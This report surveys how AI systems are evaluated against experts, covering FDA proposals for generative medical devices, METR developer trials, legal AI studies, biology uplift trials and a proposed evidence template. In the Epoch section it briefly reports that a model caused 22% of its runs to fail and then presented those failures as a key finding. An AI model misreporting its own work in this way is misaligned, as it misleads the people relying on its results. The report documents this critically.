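Benchmarks leave out real patients and working clinics, so the paper adds a second stage called clinical confirmation. Innolitics describes five approaches, in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure. The last column of the table gives the main question each approach leaves unanswered.

| Approach | What happens | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device processes inputs from past patients | How those patients would have answered its questions |
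| Shadow deployment | The device runs on live cases with its output hidden | Whether anyone would act on the output |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors consult the device | How people who are really ill would describe their symptoms |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the device's output on real cases | Whether the output improves patients' health |
| Prospective study | The device takes part in care under a fixed plan | Whether patients do better than without it, unless there is a control group |

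The FDA does not think every device needs a prospective study. That is reasonable for software that drafts a letter for a doctor to check, but less so for a device that talks to patients. Retrospective evaluation and shadow deployment work poorly for conversation because the patient never sees the device's questions. The paper also considers "virtual patient avatars" for benchmarking, but the simulated users in Bean and colleagues' study did not predict where real users would fail. The maker of a patient-facing device should therefore have to test it with people like its intended users before selling it, even if the study is short.

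### A panel or a median clinician

Open-ended advice often has no single correct answer, so the FDA suggests comparing a device with clinicians. Digital Health Insights quotes two options from the paper: a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus represents the standard of care, or "a median clinician in practice".

Matching a panel is much harder than matching the median clinician. In the earlier example of three experts who are each right 90% of the time, the majority was right about 97% of the time. A device that is right 93% of the time would beat the median clinician but fall short of the panel. The median is a suitable standard for a device that replaces one ordinary consultation, while the panel is better for a device whose advice nobody will check.

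WSGR adds that the FDA is considering a third comparison, with the care patients would get without the device. For someone who would otherwise wait months for a specialist, that could mean no care at all. This is a fair way to judge the device's benefit, but the standard is low, and meeting it in a remote clinic does not justify using the device in a city hospital. For devices that assist a clinician, the FDA says the study may need to measure the clinician and device together, as a reader study does.

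Whatever a device is compared with, someone has to decide how well it must perform. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) points out that the paper does not explain how makers should set the requirements that would determine their pass marks. She thinks this explanation should come before any discussion of testing methods.

### Is licensing doctors a good model?

The FDA calls its approach "competency-based" and compares it with the way medicine trains, examines, supervises and periodically re-evaluates doctors. Its paper cites Patel and Blumenthal (2026), Freyer and colleagues (2025), and a licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026) in support. In Innolitics's summary of the reasoning, nobody can test a device with open-ended inputs on every possible input, just as no examiner tests a doctor on every situation the doctor might meet.

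Testers can examine a model more thoroughly than the comparison with doctors suggests. A doctor sits an exam for hours or days, but a model can answer tens of thousands of questions, including 60 differently worded versions of each. Testers can also include hundreds of emergencies that few doctors ever see.

Passing an exam implies less about a model than about a doctor. An exam samples a small part of a doctor's work, and the public accepts the result because the candidate has also spent years treating patients under supervision. Examiners can also assume much that the exam doesn't test. A doctor who can explain how to read an X-ray will notice if there is no X-ray, which the models in *Science Edge Evaluation* rarely did. Doctors who know how to treat a dangerous condition usually also care whether their patient has it, and know they could lose their licence. A model's exam score is weaker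 evidence of such habits, because training can raise the score without producing them. Miglioretti and colleagues found that even doctors' test scores can be poor guides to how they practise.

Doctors' mistakes also vary more from doctor to doctor. If one doctor in 100 does not know about a dangerous drug interaction, most patients will see a doctor who does, but if a widely used model lacks that information, every patient who asks may get the same bad advice. A model can also change between two appointments, much faster than a doctor's knowledge does.

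The licensing analogy is therefore more useful for deciding the order of the tests than for setting the pass mark. A device should pass the exam before supervised use and be re-examined after every change to the model. But it should not qualify just by reaching a score that would qualify a doctor. Lenz doubts that the new terms are needed, since "benchmarking" and "clinical confirmation" essentially describe verification and validation, which device makers already have to do.

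### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after it

The paper's most contentious idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. According to WSGR, the maker could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after any model change, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for drift.

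Innolitics proposed a similar trade at an FDA advisory committee in 2024. It argues that a study before sale measures one version of a device in one population, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company with no revenue yet. Monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. For instance, a nightly test could reveal that a supplier had changed the foundation model without notice. The American Hospital Association also suggested, before the discussion paper appeared, that detailed monitoring plans could streamline clearance, according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

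Monitoring is clearly the better tool for problems that arise after launch. But if a problem is already present at launch, patients are exposed to it until monitoring finds it. Suppose software answers 10,000 patient questions a day, gives dangerous advice in one of every 1,000 answers, and clinicians review 100 random answers a day. They would need to review about 3,000 answers, which takes 30 days, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer. By then, patients would have received about 300 of them. Reviewing 3,000 answers from a shadow deployment would have given clinicians the same chance of finding the problem before any patient saw the advice.

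Withdrawing a device can also be hard once it is in wide use. Computer-aided detection for mammograms had been on sale for nine years when Fenton and colleagues published their large study of it.

Others doubt that the monitoring would happen. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are still looser than they should be and that vendors do not always keep their products working well. In the same article, the lawyer Kayla Cristales expects the FDA to rely heavily on companies for updates. Lenz reports that the agency has accepted this kind of trade in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to make it in practice. She also thinks some of the new controls may require new legal powers.

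The FDA's own recent decisions support the doubters. In April 2026 it refused Harrison.ai's petition, partly because it would have no way to evaluate the monitoring plans companies designed for themselves. Under the August proposal, though, the FDA would still review each device before sale and could examine the plan then. The FDA should also decide in advance which results would force a maker to stop selling the device, because otherwise the uncertainty could last indefinitely.

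The public sent hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Groups representing doctors and hospitals wanted developers to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). That would give companies a stronger reason to monitor their products, but they cannot do it alone because hospitals hold the records of what happened to each patient.

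The FDA intends to use the comments to inform future guidance, which could take years. Covington points out that the agency published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance years later. In the meantime, policy developed through decisions about individual products.

### What the FDA has authorised so far

Reports conflict on whether any generative AI device has passed FDA review. On 25 June 2026 the company UpDoc announced FDA clearance for what it called the first medical software to use patient-facing large language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). But in September a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI.

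The FDA cleared an UpDoc product (K253281) on 23 December 2025 as a "drug dose calculator" for adults with type 2 diabetes (FDA, 2025). A clinician sets the treatment plan, including the rules for changing the insulin dose. The patient reports blood sugar, meals and symptoms by voice, chat or keypad, and the software calculates the next dose from the clinician's rules. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the software locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

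The published documents do not mention a language model. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists clinical studies as "not applicable," though UpDoc did test whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely. The summary also requires any later change under the device's change control plan to keep the dosing logic deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same dose.

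In June, Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) left open whether the announcement referred to K253281 or to a newer clearance, but by August the consultancy was treating K253281 as the device. If that is right, both statements can be true, because a language model may hold the conversation while ordinary software calculates the dose, and the government may not count such a product as a generative device. UpDoc's clearance is therefore weak evidence that the FDA would accept a language model making clinical decisions.

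The conversation still carries risk. If a patient says "180 last night, 95 this morning" and the software records 180 as the morning reading, the calculator could correctly apply its rule to the wrong number and raise the insulin dose. Neither public summary gives an error rate for this step. A maker could measure it by having people with diabetes report known readings in their own words.

Another product, Limbic's Unpacked, has reached patients by a different route. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* identifies it as apparently the first generative device doing substantial clinical work in the US. Limbic, whose AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone, is part of an FDA pilot called TEMPO. According to MedTech Dive, companies in the pilot can collect real-world data while exempt from the usual premarket authorisation. A device in clinical use has therefore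 not necessarily been cleared, and TEMPO is already testing, on a small scale, the trade-off that the discussion paper raises.

Several other products have a breakthrough designation, which gives a device priority in FDA review but does not permit its sale. Aidoc (2026) announced one for First Read, which drafts reports on chest X-rays. MedTech Spectrum's *Aidoc receives FDA breakthrough status for AI radiology report drafting* says the designation applies to an analysis of four life-threatening findings. A company spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that Aidoc plans for the product to cover more than 100. The FDA has not cleared First Read for any finding.

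Radiologists will have to sign every report that First Read drafts, so testing the drafts alone would not be enough. Cognita CXR, a rival system that also has the FDA's breakthrough device designation, raised radiologists' detection of certain findings by 16% to 65% in its maker's internal study, according to AuntMinnie's *Cognita CXR AI secures U.S. FDA breakthrough device designation*. For either product, a convincing reader study would include drafts with realistic errors and count how many of those drafts radiologists signed without correcting them.

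## Expert comparisons in software, law and research

The FDA's rules do not cover models that draft contracts or write software, and developers can usually sell them without studying how professionals perform with them. Researchers have still adopted several parts of the reader study, including experienced professionals, random assignment and graders who do not know whose work they are judging. Different studies leave out different parts, and these omissions often limit the conclusions more than the number of participants does.

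### Blind comparison of finished work

The broadest comparison is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which uses tasks based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The tasks cover 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy, including social workers, compliance officers, film editors and estate agents. Experts compare a professional's finished work with a model's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call a tie.

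In 2025 the best models were approaching the professionals' level. In a later update, the best model won or tied about 74% of its comparisons. OpenAI treats 50% as parity, but that is too low when ties count as successes. If two equally good professionals tied in 20% of comparisons, each would win 40% and score 60%. With parity at 60%, the model would still be ahead of the professionals, but by about 14 percentage points instead of 24.

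Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs its own adaptation of GDPval and ranks the models by Elo rating, a scale borrowed from chess. In its latest scores, Claude Opus 5.5 is first with 1,866, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. Under the usual Elo formula, a model with a ten-point lead wins about 51% of comparisons, so these three are nearly tied. The ratings only compare models with each other, so a high rating does not show that a model matches a professional.

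Effort also affects the scores. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which means it would lose about 56% of comparisons between the two. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have done worse because it stopped sooner. Similarly, if a radiologist read each scan in half the usual time, a hospital would want to know whether the shorter time had made the readings less accurate.

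AI does much worse on a second benchmark of this kind, the Remote Labor Index, in which human judges compare its work with a paid professional's on real freelance projects, such as architecture, animination and web apps. At the benchmark's release, the best AI agent matched or beat the professional on only 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. Progress has been fast, but a model can be close to parity on one set of professional tasks and fail most of another. Claims that AI is as good as a professional therefore need to describe the tasks, as claims that it is more accurate than doctors need to describe the patients.

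One likely reason for the difference is that GDPval's tasks come neatly packaged. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed both benchmarks and a third, APEX-Agents. They expect progress on all three to go along with real usefulness, but think the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to show that AI could do a whole job.

GDPval most needs an arm in which professionals use the model. Patwardhan and colleagues analyse how much time and money a model could save under human oversight, but the savings depend on how well people check its work. Suppose a professional needs six hours to do a task and one hour to check a model's draft, and half of the drafts are good enough. Checking every draft and redoing the bad ones takes four hours on average, a saving of a third. If the professional wrongly approves one in five of the bad drafts, the average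 falls to 3.4 hours, but a tenth of the finished work is faulty. Only a study of people using the model can show how often they make that mistake.

### Legal work with and without AI

A randomised trial in law did include such an arm. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025) had senior law students complete six tasks, such as drafting a persuasive letter and analysing a complaint, with one of two AI tools or with none. The tools were o1-preview, a general reasoning model from OpenAI, and Vincent AI, a legal product that looks up sources before it answers.

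Depending on the task, students' productivity rose by about 34% to 140% with o1-preview and by 38% to 115% with Vincent AI. Their analysis was deeper with o1-preview, but their work also contained some invented material. Work done with Vincent AI contained about as much invented material as work done without AI. A firm that looked only at productivity would have little reason to prefer one tool to the other, even though an invented court case can seriously harm a client.

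*Hallucination-Free?* by Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) is a better source for the error rates of legal tools working alone. The researchers put more than 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support it, and found that the tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time.

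That second condition matters because a false citation is easy to miss. Anyone can check whether a case exists, but checking whether it supports the argument requires reading it. Law therefore has a reference standard for citations that is close to what a biopsy provides in medicine. It has no comparable standard for judging the strength of an argument or the wisdom of settling a claim. Good lawyers disagree about these questions, and a court may never decide them.

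Both studies used tools that newer ones have surpassed. The trial's participants were students, who may gain more from AI than a partner would and may be worse at spotting its errors. The study of research tools did not have lawyers answer the same questions, so a law firm cannot tell from its error rates whether a hurried junior lawyer would have done better.

### Software developers: felt and measured speed

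The best-known trial of AI in software comes from METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced developers, who chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists for large open-source projects. METR then randomly assigned whether the developer could use AI on each task. As in a reader study, each developer worked under both conditions, but they never repeated a task, because a programmer who has fixed a fault already knows the solution, while a radiologist may forget a mammogram in four weeks.

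Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

That result applies to early 2025 tools. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports separate results for the ten returning developers and the 47 new ones.

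| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, second trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, second trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero change. METR nevertheless thinks that AI had probably begun to speed developers up, and that the trial understates the speedup. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, so those who expected the most from it did not take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse. Of the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI.

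A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers leave out a few of the tasks best suited to it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, seven would take nine hours each and three would take two hours each, for a total of 69 hours instead of 100, a saving of 31%. If the developer leaves those three out of the trial, the measured saving is 10%.

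The original trial also had this problem to some extent. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI, and leaving out large, open-ended ones because they were hard to define. The choice of tasks may therefore account for some of the reported slowdown, but it cannot explain why developers thought they had been faster on the tasks they did submit.

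Other faults in the second trial could bias the result in either direction. Some developers did not finish all the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none. Some said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions. Developers recorded their own hours, which was difficult when an AI agent worked on one task while they worked on another. Most of all, the trial needed a list of tasks that the developers could not edit, just as readers in a reader study never choose the cases.

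METR has since piloted such a design in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants all had eight hours to make the same script for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

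Everyone in the pilot had an AI model, so nobody had a reason to decline to take part. However, the pilot therefore measures the gain from one model to the next, not the gain over working unaided. It also has only one task, which in MRMC terms makes it a reader study with a single case. Recruiting more people would not show whether the speed-up holds for other research work.

### Surveys and company records

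Surveys are much cheaper than trials, and they produce larger estimates of AI's benefits. When METR (2026) asked people how AI had changed their work, the median answers were that it made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group. METR suspects that they had in mind its earlier finding about the gap between felt and measured speed, which would mean that knowing about the bias lowers people's answers.

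Such surveys already inform claims about safety. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report drew on a survey about the use of its models, but METR (2026) concluded in a review that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the number of respondents and the framing and coarseness of the questions, and noted that well-calibrated answers of this kind are generally hard to get.

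A threefold gain in speed on one task can produce a smaller gain in value, because the rest of the job takes as long as before. If coding takes half of a developer's week and AI triples its speed, the same week's work takes two-thirds as long, which is a gain of 1.5 times.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, saw this in records of 300 million events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms. Because the firms adopted AI at different times, the researchers could compare changes in work at each adopter with changes over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted it. AI made coding more productive, but output rose by less than would be expected from that gain. After firms introduced AI agents, code reviews took longer and contained more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes.

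These firms were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the adopters may have been changing in other ways too. But the pattern resembles that of computer-aided detection in mammography, where each mark on an image added to the radiologist's work. A benchmark that scores only the code would count the AI's contribution but not the reviewer's extra hours.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI asked, as an employer would, whether a model's work was good enough to accept. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each model got about the same background information as a new employee would, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

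Graders using a rubric found that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met, on average, 65% of the requirements that Epoch's employees have to meet. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) still consider this a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of the work if a person had submitted it. They also warn that the models may have met mostly the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a length limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A grader who counted formatting, structure and clear writing could give such a report a respectable score even though its main conclusion was worthless.

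In the November round, GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82%. Hong reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached contractor level in analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to let a model grade its own work.

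The two leading models score roughly the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so the index did not reflect a 17-point difference in useful work. If the November set was about as large as October's and the gap between the models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error would be about 13 points, and the difference is probably real. But a dozen tasks from one employer are too few to tell which model would do better at an accounting firm.

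The claim that no model passed any task also depends on which tasks remain in the set. Hong and colleagues had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try and Epoch had begun to automate it. Removing solved tasks keeps a test useful for tracking progress, but it leaves only work that models still fail.

The most important thing missing from Epoch's study is a control arm of people working under the same conditions. An employee's first draft also often needs corrections and might not meet every requirement. The study could also give new employees one attempt each, without help, and have graders mark all the work without knowing whether a person or a model produced it. That would show whether 82% is far below what newcomers achieve on a first attempt or close to it.

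### Grading research judgement without a biopsy

For much expert work, no later event reveals the right answer. A pathologist can confirm a tumour, but no comparable test shows whether a research plan was the best one. Researchers have instead tried asking experts which plan they prefer and carrying the plans out.

Anthropic took the first approach in TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. A model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers judged which proposal in each pair was better. At first, their preferences agreed with those of other researchers about 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Letting the raters discuss their scores and keeping only the judgements they felt sure of raised agreement to 68%. Anthropic estimates that a human researcher would agree with the finished labels 77% of the time.

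Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs of proposals. The margin of error is about ten points, so the model probably did worse than the researchers and may have done little better than chance. A score of 90% would be harder to interpret. It would mean the model was better than most researchers at predicting which proposal their colleagues prefer, but the colleagues could be wrong about which proposal is better.

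*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) came closer to the second approach. Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 recruited experts designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended problems in AI research, while the same coding agent ran everyone's experiments. This kept differences in programming skill from deciding the result, just as a reader study controls for differences between cases by giving every radiologist the same images.

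Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best expert attempt on each task, needing about 43% as much for the same progress. The best of three attempts by equally skilled people will on average be about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the model's lead over a typical expert was probably larger. The model's efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

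This is strong evidence that the model chooses experiments well when the problem is already set and computing power is the main cost. Epoch found that models struggle with open-ended research, but it also asked them to find a worthwhile idea and write up what they learned, which may explain the different result. TasteVal's main gap is that it has no arm in which experts work with the model. Its sample of eight problems is also small.

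A larger study would be expensive. One of the VIPER sub-studies collected 4,360 mammogram readings. The same number of eight-hour tasks would take about 35,000 hours and cost over $5 million at the $150 an hour METR first paid. Studies of long tasks therefore tend to have few experts or few tasks.

When a study uses people's preferences in place of correct answers, style can also decide the result. Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, analysed 48,864 votes in which people compared AI answers and also rated them on separate qualities. In about 17% of the votes, the person picked an answer they had rated worse on at least one quality. Some chose the friendlier answer even though it had accomplished less. That can be reasonable in a casual chat, but not for a legal opinion or a safety analysis.

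Prolific also found that how a person judges is partly a stable trait, so a grader's taste for polish will not average out over many tasks. Hiding the author's name does little to prevent bias if the style reveals who the author is. To reduce these problems, a study can have someone rewrite both pieces in the same format before grading, or have graders look for factual errors before giving their overall preference.

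### Trials where no effect is the reassuring result

Some trials use the same two arms to test whether a model is dangerous. Developers and governments worry that AI could help untrained people do harmful work in biology, so researchers randomly assign novices to do harmless stand-in tasks with or without a language model. If the two groups do equally well, the model appears to add little risk.

Language models clearly help novices on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with ordinary internet access answered about 5% of questions correctly, compared with more than 17% for novices who also had language models. The odds of a correct answer were about four times as high with the models (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). Only one benchmark, which required long written answers, showed no clear difference.

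In a real laboratory, the effect was much weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest and longest randomised trial of this kind, with 153 participants. About 5% of those with language models completed the whole series of tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet. However, the models reduced the time and number of attempts people needed for one task. Laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to put into words, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

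With so few people completing the series, the margin of error on the difference is between seven and eight percentage points, so the result is compatible with models nearly doubling the success rate. A trial of this size would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting a true doubling from 7% to 14%. An 80% chance would have required roughly 300 people in each arm.

Small gains at each step of a project can compound. Suppose a project has five independent steps and a novice has a 60% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all five is about 8%. If a model raises the chance at each step to 70%, the overall chance rises to about 17%. Testing the steps separately gives more statistical power because more people complete each step than the whole project, but anyone making a safety claim must also consider how the gains combine.

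A developer should therefore choose the largest acceptable increase in success in advance, and claim safety only if the whole confidence interval for that increase lies below this limit. This reverses the logic of a non-inferiority margin. A trial too small to meet this standard should count as inconclusive.

Developers also have opposite incentives in usefulness and safety trials. In a usefulness trial, a model looks worse than it is if participants barely know how to use it, so the developer has good reason to train them. In a safety trial, the same lack of training makes the model look safer. The laboratory study suggests that future trials could give participants more training. It also tested models from mid-2025, and a null result for those cannot be assumed to hold for stronger ones. Because the developer benefits if a safety trial is too weak to detect a risk, an independent group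 should choose the models, train the participants and set the size of the trial.

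## A template for evidence before deployment

Companies that sell AI for legal or financial work usually have no equivalent of the FDA to decide what they must prove before selling it. The template below is a proposal that no regulator has adopted. It covers the claim a developer wants to make, the study that would support the claim, and the conditions for releasing and withdrawing the system. A developer could fill it in before a study, a buyer could send it to a vendor, and a regulator could require it with an application. The worked example uses an imaginary AI system that reviews commercial contracts.

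### Published frameworks

Medicine has a reporting checklist for each stage of evidence. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) sets out the minimum details an accuracy study should report. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers small, early studies in live care and has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. CONSORT-AI (2020) covers randomised trials. It adds 14 items to the standard checklist, including the algorithm's version, the handling of input data and an analysis of errors, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, a review from October 2026, still uses CONSORT-AI as the standard.

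The equivalents for frontier models are newer and less settled. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting benchmark results in developers' model reports, starting with chemical and biological risks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with this standard. The developers reported many of the details in the standard inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the reports. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) adds steps to take before a test, such as piloting it and checking whether models can recognise or game it.

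*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) is the closest match to CONSORT-AI. It contains 33 guidelines for randomised trials of AI systems, but nobody has yet tested whether following them improves studies.

These frameworks mostly cover how to design and report a study, and a team can report a weak study in full detail. The template therefore adds pass marks and rules for what happens after release.

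### Matching the evidence to the claim

The evidence a system needs depends on what its developer claims and how much harm could result if the claim is wrong. In the table below, stakes are low if users would notice an error and could easily undo it, and high if an error could do serious damage or stay hidden for a long time. The FDA's proposed grid for generative AI similarly sorts devices by independence and harm. In a limited live trial, a few people use the system on real work while someone else checks the results.

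| Claim | Least evidence if stakes are low | Least evidence if stakes are high |
|---|---|---|
| The system is accurate on a stated kind of case | Standalone test | Standalone test on fresh cases, then shadow deployment |
| It is as accurate as experts | Standalone test, with some experts answering the same cases | Reader study that also tests the AI alone, then shadow deployment |
| Experts work better or faster with it | Reader study | Reader study, then limited live trial |
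| It can work without an expert's review | Shadow deployment | Shadow deployment, then randomised trial |
| Patients or clients fare better | Randomised trial with short follow-up | Randomised trial that lasts long enough for serious harms to appear |

Contract review counts as high-stakes even when a lawyer checks everything, because a bad clause may do no damage until a dispute years later. A developer who claims that lawyers work better with the system would therefore need a reader study and then a limited live trial.

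### Part one: the claim

| Field | Contract-review example |
|---|---|
| Task | Flag clauses that depart from the buyer's playbook (its written list of acceptable terms) and draft replacements |
| User | In-house lawyers with at least two years' experience |
| Population | Purchase contracts in English, under US law, drafted by the supplier |
| Comparator | The same kind of lawyer with the usual templates, search tools and colleagues, but no AI review |
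| System | One named model version, with its prompt, settings, document tools and playbook file |
| Main measure | Share of serious problems that the lawyer finds |
| Unacceptable errors | Reporting that liability is capped when it is not, quoting a clause that does not exist, changing text without marking the change |

Developers neglect the comparator field more often than any other. *HumanVQA* (2026) checked the reports behind 101 benchmarks that test how models interpret images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated how much time the people had.

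The choice of comparator can also change the conclusion. In a 2025 study of 30 contract-drafting tasks, the best AI tool produced a reliable draft for 22 tasks (73.3%) and the best lawyer for 21 (70%), according to LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025). Lawyers as a group produced reliable drafts 56.7% of the time, according to Artificial Lawyer's *AI Tools Sometimes Better Than Human Lawyers* (2025). A vendor could truthfully advertise a lead of about three percentage points or about 17, so the template requires the vendor to choose a comparator before the study.

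*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* provides a standard sentence with blanks for the users, the kind of AI access, the effect, the comparison, the period and the limits of the finding. For contract review, the sentence might read: "Over three months, access to version 4.2 raised the share of serious problems that in-house lawyers found in US purchase contracts by two percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 5.2), compared with their usual tools; other contracts and versions need further evidence." A developer who cannot fill in every blank is probably claiming more than the study supports.

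The template applies to claims, such as a company's advertisement to law firms that its model can review contracts. Makers of general-purpose models may object that nobody can complete a form for each of their products' countless uses, but they would need one only for the uses they advertise. Untested uses can remain available, provided that the company does not market the model for them.

For everything else, the developer can sample. Specialists could grade the replies to 1,000 randomly chosen requests for medical, legal or financial advice, from users who had agreed to this. If 5% of the replies were harmful, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points, however many different uses the requests covered. Similarly, an opinion poll of 1,000 people is about as precise for a large country as for a small one. A random sample would contain few examples of any rare use, so the developer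 should add more requests of the most dangerous kinds.

### Part two: the study plan

| Field | Contract-review example |
|---|---|
| Cases | 240 recent contracts from several companies, all unseen by the developer, and 60 more held back |
| Correct answers | Three senior lawyers with no ties to the developer |
| Experts | 24 in-house lawyers from at least eight companies, trained on other contracts |
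| Arms | Lawyer alone, lawyer with the AI, and the AI alone with five runs per contract |
| Margin | A loss of at most three percentage points in the share of serious problems found |
| Other conditions for success | Less time per contract, and at most one extra unfounded objection for every two contracts |
| Subgroups | Four types of contract, and junior and senior lawyers |
| Stopping rule | One check halfway, which can end the study only for failure |

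**Cases.** A public benchmark such as *ContractEval* (2025), which tests whether models can find risky clauses, can screen out weak systems first with little effort. The main study needs real contracts that are new to the developer. It would be easier to have lawyers plant problems in clean contracts, but skill at finding those may not transfer to other problems. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) trained a model to find planted problems, then tested it on checklists drawn from official commentary on Japanese model contracts. The training did not transfer, and the model found only 24% of the points. Claude Opus found 47.5%, though a Claude model did the grading and may have favoured it.

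**Arms.** No lawyer reviews the same contract twice, which rules out memory effects. The 24 lawyers form four groups of six, and each group receives 60 contracts. For each contract, three lawyers chosen at random from the group review it with the AI, and the other three review it without. Each lawyer reviews 30 contracts with the AI and 30 without, for a total of 1,440 reviews.

**Correct answers.** Experienced lawyers often disagree about contracts. Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2024), in *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers*, asked senior lawyers to check ten procurement contracts against a playbook and took the majority view as correct. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the senior lawyers scored 0.72, the junior lawyers 0.77 and the staff of outsourcing firms 1. The outsourced staff agreed perfectly but still missed about 18% of the issues. In *Where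 Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), two legally trained people judged whether French court decisions had applied an article of law without citing it. They agreed on only 66.6% of cases.

The three senior lawyers should therefore work separately, without seeing the AI's output. A problem counts if at least two of them consider it serious, and the study reports results separately for the problems all three agreed on. The lawyers will miss some problems that a participant or the AI finds, so after the reviews they should rule on every flagged clause that was not on their list, without knowing who flagged it. Mixing in clauses that nobody flagged would stop them from assuming that every clause they see is suspect.

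**Margin.** A company can use the system's savings to calculate the largest loss of accuracy it should accept. Suppose the AI saves half an hour of a junior lawyer's time per contract. That is worth about $40 at the hourly cost in Martin and colleagues' study, which was about $79. If a contract contains two serious problems on average and a missed one costs $500, each percentage point of lost detection costs $10 per contract. A loss of four points would cancel the saving, so the margin has to be smaller than that, and the example uses three points.

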